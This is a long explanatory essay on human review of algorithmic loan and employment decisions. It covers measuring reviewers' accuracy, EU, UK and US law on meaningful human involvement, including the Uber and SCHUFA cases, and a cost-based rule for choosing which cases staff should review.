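A company can learn much more by checking whether the overrides were right. For yes-or-no decisions, review raises accuracy if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. The company can therefore check just the 75 changed cases instead of all 1,000 files, provided it has a record of what the software recommended before each review and a reliable way to judge those cases.

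That check wouldn't show how many mistakes the officers missed. A bank can estimate the catch rate by planting errors. It might take old applications whose borrowers repaid in full, attach a recommendation to refuse, and mix them into the officers' queues. It should also include old applications with the right recommendation, to measure false overrides, and make sure no test decision reaches a customer. The faulty scores in Allegheny County were an accidental version of this test.

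The bank needs to plant a fair number of errors to get a useful estimate of how many an officer catches. If an officer catches 30% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and with 200 errors it would be about 6. Officers may also be more alert if they know about the test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the bank plants only absurd errors, the test will overstate how well officers catch real ones.

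A bank can measure how much the score sways its officers by having a second officer judge a random sample of the same files without seeing the score or the first decision. If the first officers agree with the model on 97% of files and the second officers agree with it on 85%, the first officers are probably deferring to the score. That could be harmless, because the model may be right in many of the cases where the second officers disagree with it. The bank still has to find out who was right. The two officers may also share a prejudice, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

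Time per case is useful mainly for identifying applications that reviewers didn't read. An officer who confirms a 20-page application in eight seconds hasn't read it, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

Tracking outcomes seems like the most direct test, but companies see only some of them. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays if an officer approves a loan that the model would have refused, but not if the officer refuses one that the model would have approved. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they reject. A bank could approve a small random sample of the loans that its officers want to refuse and see how many borrowers repay, though it would have to accept some losses.

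To detect discrimination, the company has to examine decisions across many cases together. It should compare the software's recommendations, the officers' overrides and the final outcomes for different groups. Otherwise it could miss a biased model that officers follow, or a fair model that they override mostly to the disadvantage of one group.

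## What the law requires of the human in the decision

The legal test is mostly whether a person took a real part in the decision. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement, and each law words the standard differently. None of the versions below sets a minimum share of the model's mistakes that the person must catch. A bank that measures how many its loan officers catch therefore can't tell from the result whether its decisions are lawful, and a careful officer who makes those decisions slightly worse could still satisfy every version.

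European and British data protection law gives people extra rights when a company makes a decision about them without meaningful human involvement, and sometimes prohibits such decisions. Most of these rights don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved. Several newer laws apply whenever software had enough influence on a decision, even if a human made it.

### The EU's rule on automated decisions

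Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The right covers decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as a loan refusal or a dismissal. A company may still leave such a decision to software if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

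European data protection authorities do not read "solely" in Article 22 literally, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law. In their view, a company cannot escape the article by having a clerk press a button. They require the human's part to be more than symbolic, and the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision. They expect much the same of someone who reviews an automated decision afterwards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has quoted their guidance that this reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

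The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have had to give her one.

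It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores and passes them to its own officers. The Court's concern that companies would circumvent Article 22 applies to such a bank too, but the bank can't blame an outside agency for its own failure to explain. The Court also didn't specify how much influence counts as drawing "strongly" on a score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. The bank might tell our loan applicant that the model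 would have approved her if she hadn't missed the three credit-card payments. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

### What Uber could and couldn't prove

Uber's disputes with its drivers show what evidence of human involvement can persuade a court. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, Uber told the court that software detected possible fraud and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required the team to consider facts besides the software's output.

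The court nevertheless found that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings, adds that the court had no examples of, or figures on, cases the team had decided after talking to the driver. Nothing showed that the team's investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

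The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is imperfect evidence, since a manager can hold one after already deciding the outcome, and a reviewer can study a file carefully without calling anyone. But Uber could prove that the interview had happened, while its protocols showed only what staff were supposed to do.

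Uber was slow to comply with the ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

A much larger penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. As CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains, the authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently deactivated others because of low customer ratings. It found no human intervention at all in these decisions. (CNIL is the French data protection authority, which worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case.)

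Uber disputes part of this, saying that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, a Reuters report. It has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the finding on suspensions is a warning to other companies. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant decisions because drivers can't earn money through the app while Uber blocks their accounts.

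The same reasoning creates a problem for "AI screens, human decides", because no human helped decide on the applicants the software screened out. A recruiter's careful review of the remaining applicants doesn't help the employer justify those rejections.

WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, wants the courts to apply Article 22 to much smaller decisions. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by Rechtspraak, it claims that Uber breaks the rule when software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. No company could have a person consider every ride. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it runs these systems.

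### Changes to EU law

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions.

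The change may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that a draft compromise among member states had apparently dropped it. Negotiations continued with the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 27 May. In November 2026, Mills & Reeve still described Article 22 in its existing form, so companies should plan to comply with that version.

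The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classifies as high-risk. These include hiring, evaluating and dismissing staff, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. Car insurance isn't on the list, and the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, such as a model that might lead a bank to close a customer's account.

Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. For example, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell employees and applicants that they are using such a system.

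None of this guarantees that a human will consider each case. A bank could perhaps satisfy Articles 14 and 26 by having a well-trained employee monitor its lending model, while its decisions remained solely automated under the GDPR. Article 86 does more for the individual by letting her ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision, even if a human made it. The decision must be based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

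The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

Drivers and couriers may get stronger protection sooner. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account of someone who works through a digital platform. The platform must give written reasons and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. The directive also forbids platforms from punishing staff for doing their job of overseeing automated systems, which could make them less afraid to overrule the software. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and workers' rights will depend on how each country does so.

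### The UK permits more automation

The UK took the opposite approach to the EU's general ban. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

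Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A company can usually make significant decisions this way, but it must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the company reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement.

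ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) offers more detail. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Under this draft guidance, a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
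- take into account the relevant data and factors

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. If a bank checks one in ten of its model's rejections, the other nine have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A decision is also still solely automated if a person reviews it only when the customer challenges it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits this way.

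In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The example doesn't mention whether the manager asked the employee why she was late, so the standard may be less demanding than the one Uber failed to meet in Amsterdam.

Companies should also keep a record of how the human took part. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Agreement alone shouldn't be enough to reach that conclusion, because the system may be right.

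The guidance could still change. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) calls it a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) said that code was still forthcoming in November.

### State and city rules in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so an employer's duties depend on where it operates.

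California has the most precise definition of human involvement. Its privacy rules on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses software to replace a human decision-maker entirely or almost entirely in lending, housing, education, employment, pay or health care. The rules do not apply if a person who takes part in the decision knows how to interpret and use the software's output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

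Businesses that don't meet the test have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules. They must notify people before using the technology, give them access to information about how it worked in their case, and usually let them opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and pay decisions are also excepted from the opt-out requirement, so a rejected job applicant isn't guaranteed an opt-out or an appeal.

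On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which covers firing and discipline. The bill prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems for these decisions and imposes extra duties on those that rely primarily on them, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) says a human must review and corroborate the decision when software was the main evaluator. Employees have the right to know whether their employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision.

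New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal. An employer that uses software to replace or substantially assist a person's judgement must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, such as assessment by a person, but the employer can lawfully refuse the request.

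Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops several of the original duties, including impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" a decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

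The law also requires disclosures after an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that adverse outcomes include materially worse prices and pay as well as lost opportunities. An increase in a driver's insurance premium could qualify, although a 4% increase may not be material. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026) says the law's requirements include notice before use, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general must first finish writing the rules under it, and a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it further.

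### The rules side by side

| Law | Decisions covered | Human role required | Notice | Right to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies | That the decision is automated, how it works and its likely consequences | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the company relies on contract or consent |
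| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from 2 December 2027) | High-risk uses, including hiring, staff management and credit | Oversight by competent people with authority | That the company uses a high-risk system | Explanation only |
| Platform Work Directive (national laws due by 2 December 2026) | Decisions about people who work through platforms | A human must restrict, suspend or end accounts | Which automated systems the platform uses, and written reasons for serious decisions | Yes, with a reply within two weeks |
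| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Usually none, if safeguards are in place | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California privacy rules (compliance by 1 January 2027) | Lending, housing, education, employment, pay and health care | None, but involvement that meets the three-part test avoids the rules | Before use | Opt-out or appeal to a human, with exceptions |
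| California SB 947 | Firing and discipline | Review and corroboration if software is the main evaluator; no sole reliance on software | That the employer used AI | Access to the data |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | None | Ten business days before use | Can request an alternative, which the employer may refuse |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027 unless delayed) | Employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services | None before the decision | Before use and after an adverse outcome | Meaningful human review |

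The notices mostly concern the software. A company can comply with most of these laws without telling an applicant what its staff did, so human involvement can count as meaningful under the law even if the applicant never learns of it. A notice that mentions only the software would correct customers who wrongly assume a human judged them, but it could mislead an applicant whose file a loan officer read carefully.

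### Two hundred dismissals in an hour

Suppose an employer uses software that rates all staff and proposes dismissing 200 of them. A manager approves every name in an hour, spending an average of 18 seconds on each. One of the 200 is our saleswoman, whose sales fell while she trained new colleagues.

Under the GDPR, the manager's ability to cross her name off wouldn't be enough, because he had no time to consider anything beyond the software's proposal and didn't speak to her. After the Uber rulings, a court would probably treat the dismissals as solely automated. The employer would then need an exception and would struggle to find one. Employees are rarely free to refuse their employer's request for consent, and it is hard to see why an employment contract would make it necessary to dismiss people without a human considering their cases.

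The manager does better on some of the ICO's criteria, because he could influence the outcome, had authority to change it, and may have had suitable training. But he didn't properly assess each decision or take the relevant data into account, so his involvement wasn't meaningful. This alone wouldn't make the dismissals unlawful under British data protection law, although they might still breach employment law. The employer would have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions, and it probably hasn't arranged any if it thought the manager's clicks made the decisions human.

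In California, the manager fails the part of the privacy test that requires him to analyse the output and other relevant information. SB 947 poses a more serious problem for the employer, which broke the prohibition if it relied solely on the software. If the employer argues that the manager's approval also counted, it still relied primarily on the software and needed a human to corroborate each dismissal, which he could hardly have done in 18 seconds. Courts have yet to interpret the new law, but the employer's position looks weak either way.

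Colorado's duties would apply no matter how long the manager took, because the software clearly had a material influence. New York City's law wouldn't apply, since it doesn't cover dismissals.

A different definition could produce the opposite result. For the UK's intelligence services, the Data (Use and Access) Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The manager had 200 such opportunities, so his decisions would not count as entirely automated under that definition, even if he had approved the whole list with one click.

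The hour alone isn't conclusive, though. The manager might have spent the previous two weeks reading files and talking to supervisors, and used the hour only to record his decisions. At 20 minutes per person, this would have taken about 67 hours, and he would need notes or other evidence to show that he did it. Or the employer might be closing a warehouse and using software to list everyone who works there. In that case a human made the real decision. The ICO doesn't consider a system to make its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a human has set.

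### Why nominal review can pay

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a human for show. A loan officer who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications needs 167 hours. At ten seconds each, he needs less than three, and the bank can still claim that a human made the decisions. If that claim succeeds, Article 22 doesn't apply. The applicant gets the same answer the model would have given her, but loses the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which she would have had if the bank had openly let the model decide alone.

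A customer or employee might also lose the right to an explanation if a human takes part in the decision. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting that right under the GDPR to solely automated decisions. He argues that the regulation's wording allows a broader reading, and cites a 2020 case in which the Austrian regulator granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. He prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, which EU lawmakers added after the draft that Metikoš discussed, should fill part of this gap for high-risk systems.

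Some evidence suggests that human review is often weaker than it should be. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied solely on these tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* (2026). Some of these employers may not have known how much human involvement the law requires, and others may have started with careful reviewers who later had too many applications to read, so the finding doesn't show that they were trying to avoid the law.

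A company that reviews decisions only nominally may not face consequences for years. An applicant can't see how long an officer spent on her file, so she has little reason to complain. The French complaint against Uber dates from 2020, and the fine for automated decisions came six years later. But the fine was almost 2% of Uber's annual turnover, according to Mills & Reeve. If it is upheld on appeal, it could persuade other large companies that nominal review isn't worth the risk.

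Courts and regulators can discourage nominal review by requiring proof of what reviewers did, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. The *SCHUFA* ruling has a similar effect, because the earlier score can still be the decision even if a lender signs off at the end. Both approaches leave open how much review is enough.

The UK has made full automation easier, which reduces the incentive to pretend that a human decided. A British bank can usually let its model decide alone if it provides the required safeguards, but it can still save the cost of notices and appeals by pretending that an officer decided. More people will also face decisions that no human considered beforehand.

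Colorado's approach removes most of the benefit of nominal review, since a company can't escape its duties by adding someone who just clicks "approve". It also removes a legal reward for careful review, because an employer whose managers investigate every case owes much the same notices as one whose managers approve everything, as long as software materially influenced both sets of decisions. Companies may instead argue that the software's influence wasn't material. For example, a manager could add a sentence of his own to each of the 200 dismissals, and the employer could then claim that the software's rating was only one factor among several.

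## Where in the process people should take part

A company that wants real human involvement has to decide where to put its reviewers, and it rarely has enough of them for every case. People can take part at seven stages of an evaluation: setting the criteria, checking the data, scoring, deciding, delivering the result, hearing appeals and auditing. The stages differ in how many mistakes a reviewer can prevent and how much of the reviewer's work the customer or employee can see.

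### From the criteria to the audit

Software can find which facts predicted repayment or good sales in the past, but people have to set the criteria by deciding what the company is looking for and which facts it may fairly use. A bank might decide, for example, that payments missed during a spell of unemployment should count for less than others. A bad criterion causes the same mistake in thousands of cases, which reviewers then have to catch one at a time. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates lose out in screening because their CVs don't match the job description exactly. A manager who deletes a needless requirement from the description may help more applicants, in less time, than a recruiter who rereads rejected CVs. Applicants notice this work only if the employer publishes its criteria. Setting criteria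 becomes a formality when a committee just approves the software's default settings.

When checking the data, a person can discover that a correct number is misleading. Our saleswoman's sales did fall by a fifth, so no automatic check would flag the figure, but a colleague could explain that she was training new staff. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis in business administration, Narayanan (2025) used HR data to test eight tools that automate the building of predictive models. The tools gave users little help in finding proxy variables, such as a postcode that lets a model discriminate indirectly, so whoever checks the data has to know what to look for. The saleswoman would notice this stage if her employer showed her the record and asked whether anything was missing. She might not think to ask about it herself, since only three of the 21 people whom Yurrita and colleagues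 interviewed about holiday rentals wanted to know what humans did in preparing the training data or developing the system. Data checking is a formality if the checker approves a summary without comparing any records with the originals.

People have the least to add to scoring, where consistency matters most. In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, participants who could adjust a model's estimates made them slightly worse. A person can supply something the model lacks, such as an assessment of an interview, but it is probably safer to keep that assessment separate than to let the person adjust the score. Applicants can't see what people do at this stage. An employee who only enters the data or starts the model adds nothing to the evaluation, although a company might still call that employee a human in the loop.

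At the decision stage, a person can weigh circumstances that the criteria didn't anticipate. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, banks often let the system approve or reject an application immediately if the calculated risk falls within a predefined range. Risk analysts review the unclear cases and can decide differently. An applicant may notice the analyst if he calls her with a question, but otherwise she has to trust the bank that a person was involved. As the 18-second dismissals showed, this stage becomes a formality when reviewers only have time to confirm the system's result.

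A person who delivers the result can explain it, answer questions and sometimes discover a mistake. Our loan applicant might hear that she was rejected because of three missed payments and reply that she has since repaid them all. This is the stage she notices most. Human involvement is also easy to fake here, because an employee who reads from a script and can't reopen the case does nothing for her that a cheaper letter couldn't.

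Appeals let the reviewer hear evidence that nobody had when the company made the decision. But an applicant who appeals may not be able to tell whether the reviewer considered her argument or just looked at the same score again.

An auditor can find patterns that don't show up in any single file, such as a model rejecting older applicants more often. Software can calculate the differences between groups, but people have to decide which differences need a justification and what to change. An audit accomplishes little unless someone has to act on its findings. Few of the tools Narayanan tested had built-in ways to monitor bias after a company started using a model. The people being evaluated see almost nothing of an audit, which may be why it mattered least to the job seekers in the conjoint experiment.

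Customers and employees often don't see the human work that prevents the most mistakes. A company that wants to please them has a reason to put its staff at the end of the process, where staff can make phone calls. If it wants better decisions, it should probably have staff work on the criteria and the data first, and then choose carefully which individual decisions they review.

### Which decisions are worth reviewing

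A review is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents cost more, on average, than the mistakes it causes plus the reviewer's time. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong about a particular case, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of a review. As before, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* his false override rate. With probability *p* there is a mistake to correct, and he corrects it with probability *c*. With probability 1 − *p* the software is right, and he spoils its decision with probability *f*. Review therefore pays when

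pcL − (1 − p)fL > k

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p > (k/L + f)/(c + f)

Suppose a loan officer catches half of the model's mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its right decisions. A mistake costs $2,000, and a 20-minute review costs $15. Review lowers the expected cost when the model's chance of being wrong is above (15/2,000 + 0.05)/(0.5 + 0.05), or just above 10%. The bank should send the officer only the applications above that threshold.

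Most of that threshold comes from the officer's mistakes. If his time were free, the threshold would still be 9.1%. If he wrongly changed only 2% of correct decisions, it would fall to 5.3%. A bank that wants to review more cases therefore gains more from more accurate reviewers than from cheaper ones.

Now suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications and knows roughly how often its model is wrong about each type. All the numbers in this example are invented.

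| Applications | Chance that the model is wrong | Mistakes before review | Average gain from reviewing one application |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7,000 | 2% | 140 | −$93 |
| 1,500 | 8% | 120 | −$27 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | $105 |
| 500 | 40% | 200 | $325 |

If officers reviewed all 10,000 applications, the bank would lose $424,000 compared with letting the model decide alone. If they reviewed only the 1,500 applications in the last two rows, it would gain $267,500, even though 260 of the 660 mistakes are in applications they wouldn't review.

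The bank may not have enough staff even for that. If officers have time for 800 reviews, they should take all 500 applications in the last row and 300 from the row above, for a gain of $194,000. If they picked 800 at random, the bank would lose about $34,000. Most of their effort would go to decisions that were already right, although random selection seems fair and is simple to explain.

The same approach can help a company look for discrimination. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes ranking individual hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected them. In the paper's test, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions at random or by the candidate's group. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates. An employer could use this ranking to find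 many victims of bias quickly, but it would have to look beyond the top 5% for nearly half of them.

### When the model is wrong about its own mistakes

To apply the rule, the bank has to estimate *p*, the chance that it is making the wrong decision about a borrower, by investigating past decisions and counting the mistakes at each level of confidence. It can't use a credit score as *p*, because the score estimates the chance that the borrower will default.

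A model's confidence is well calibrated if its estimated chance of error matches how often it is wrong. For example, it should be wrong in 10% of the cases to which it assigns a 10% chance of error. Suppose that 2,000 of the 7,000 supposedly safe applications come from people with short credit histories, and that the model is wrong in 15% of them. Reviewing these applications would gain the bank $50 each, or $100,000 in total, but they never reach an officer because the model assigns them a 2% chance of error. If the model instead overestimates its chance of error, staff waste time on unnecessary reviews. For example, if it is wrong in 8% of the 1,000 applications in the third row rather than 20%, reviewing them loses $27,000 instead of gaining $105,000.

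The bank can test its estimates by regularly investigating a random sample of the files that officers would normally skip. A thorough check of 200 supposedly safe applications should find about four mistakes. If it finds 15, there is a problem with the estimates. At $60 per file, the check would cost only $12,000. Officers needn't change any decisions until someone has confirmed the mistakes.

The catch rate may also vary by type of case. The model is often uncertain about an application because the facts point in both directions, which makes the decision hard for an officer too. But when the model is confidently wrong because a database contains someone else's debt, an officer who looks up the original record can spot the error immediately. The bank should therefore measure its officers' catch and false override rates separately for each type of case.

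### Whose losses count

So far, every mistake has cost $2,000. Suppose instead that lending to someone who won't repay costs the bank $6,000, while rejecting someone who would repay costs it $1,000 in lost profit. The officer's two error rates stay the same.

A reviewer who checks an acceptance might prevent a $6,000 loss and can cause at most a $1,000 one, so a bank that counts only its own losses would review acceptances whenever the chance that the model is wrong is above about 2%. Checking a rejection can save the bank $1,000 but might cost it $6,000, so the bank would review rejections only when that chance is above about 39%.

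A wrongful rejection also hurts the applicant. Without a car, she might have to turn down work or spend two more hours a day on buses. If the bank counts a wrongful rejection as costing her $5,000 on top of its own $1,000, the two kinds of mistake become equally expensive, and the threshold is about 9.5% for both acceptances and rejections. The thresholds become equal because the bank now counts her losses, not because the officer has become better at his job.

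### Good news or bad news?

Yalcin Williams and Puntoni also advise involving people in acceptances, but for a different reason, which is that human involvement earns the most goodwill there. Accepted applicants become customers whose goodwill may be worth something for years, while a rejected applicant may never deal with the company again.

There is some evidence that human review of borrowers helps lenders, though it makes borrowing more expensive on average. LendingClub, an American lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and finds that those whom people verified got significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes to the rates also predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. A higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, but the paper attributes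 the result to better screening by the reviewers, who apparently noticed risks that the AI had missed.

The main argument against concentrating on acceptances is that an officer who reviews only those can take loans away but can't correct a wrongful rejection. Wrongful rejections are the errors that harm applicants most directly and that a bank is least likely to discover by itself. The legal rights to contest a decision or have a person review it are also mostly useful to people who received an unfavorable decision.

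The two positions address different problems, and a company has to decide which matters more. A country club that accepts everyone who applies can't wrongly reject anyone, so it might as well use its staff to welcome people. When a decision affects someone's income, home or ability to borrow, wrongly rejecting them does much more harm than making their acceptance feel a little less personal, so the company should give priority to reviewing doubtful rejections.

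This doesn't mean a person should review every rejection. If the model is almost certainly right to reject an application, an officer is more likely to make the decision worse than better. The company may still have to involve an officer for legal reasons, but it shouldn't expect this to make its decisions more accurate.

### Separating the decision from the news

A company could try to get both benefits by separating who decides from who delivers the news. The bank's model could approve the clear cases, and an employee could call the successful applicants to congratulate them and explain the loan. Loan officers would spend their time on doubtful rejections.

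It is uncertain how much goodwill those calls would earn. Yalcin and colleagues varied who made the decision, so their main results don't show how customers react when a person only announces a model's decision. Their explanation suggests the call might not help much, because an applicant who feels reduced to a number by the model could feel the same after a friendly employee reads out its decision. But customers responded to an algorithm called Sam much as they did to a person, which suggests friendly contact could be enough. A bank could find out by phoning a random half of the applicants its model approves, then asking all the approved applicants what they think of the bank.

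The calls also use up staff time. If the bank approves 6,000 applications and each call takes five minutes, the calls take 500 hours in total. Officers could use that time to review all 1,500 of the applications above the threshold in the earlier example. A bank without enough staff time for both has to choose between pleasing the people it accepts and finding the people it was wrong to reject.

Having employees deliver a model's decisions also risks deceiving customers. An employee who says "I'm delighted to approve your loan" is taking credit for the model's decision. The bank would have to train its callers not to do this, although customers might well be more pleased by the false claim.

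Separating the roles can be worse when the news is bad. Suppose the saleswoman's manager has to tell her about a low rating that he didn't choose, can't explain and can't change. Talking to him gives her no better chance of being understood than an email would. If he could send the rating back with an account of the training she did, the conversation would become a way to find mistakes. Companies should give anyone who delivers bad news the power to reopen the case, even if someone else makes the final decision.

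### What reviewers need

Reviewers can play an active role only if the company gives them authority, time, information beyond the score, a chance to form their own view, and protection when they disagree with the software.

Reviewers need authority to change the result in practice as well as on paper. If a loan officer can accept the model's recommendation with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to override it, he will probably do so only in extreme cases. A bank that wants a second opinion on large loans could require one whether or not the officer agrees with the model.

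Lack of time may hurt some applicants more than others. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a study of loan officers at a major Chinese bank. When the officers' attention was stretched, they were more likely to reject applicants of low socioeconomic status without careful review. A busy officer may not realise this, because each quick rejection can seem reasonable. When applications double, the company should send officers only the most doubtful ones instead of halving the time for each. The company must then admit that software decides more cases alone, which may have legal consequences, but officers will have time to review the cases they receive properly.

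The third requirement is information that the model doesn't have. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed loans from a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where officers made decisions based on an AI model's recommendations. The officers added more profit, beyond what the recommendations achieved, when they used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database. An example is a shopkeeper's explanation of why sales fell last spring. A company can help by letting officers telephone applicants and request documents, and by treating this as part of the job instead of as a delay.

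Officers should also record a first judgement before they see the score, since wrong advice influences people more when it comes first. But if the bank selects cases with the threshold rule, an officer whose queue contains only doubtful rejections knows that the model rejected every applicant in it, even if the software hides the score. The bank could mix in some applications that the model approved, so that being in the queue reveals less. If one file in four is an approval, a quarter of the officer's time goes into keeping his judgement independent, and the bank would have to decide whether that is a good use of his time.

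Finally, the lender shouldn't penalise officers just for overriding the model. When it investigates loans that went bad, it should include those where the officer followed the model as well as those where he overruled it. Officers still need some supervision, because Chen and colleagues found that they added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. For example, an officer who earns a bonus for every loan has a reason to approve bad ones. The lender should judge him by whether his decisions were sound given the information he had.

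### Making an appeal worth the trouble

Appeals are another way to choose which cases people review, and they have the advantage that the applicant, who often has information that the model lacks, helps to choose. In the earlier example, reviewing a whole group of rejected applicants isn't worthwhile if the model is wrong about 8% of them, but reviewing only those who appeal is worthwhile if it is wrong about 30% of those. Appeals also can't hurt the applicants the model accepted, because they have no reason to appeal.

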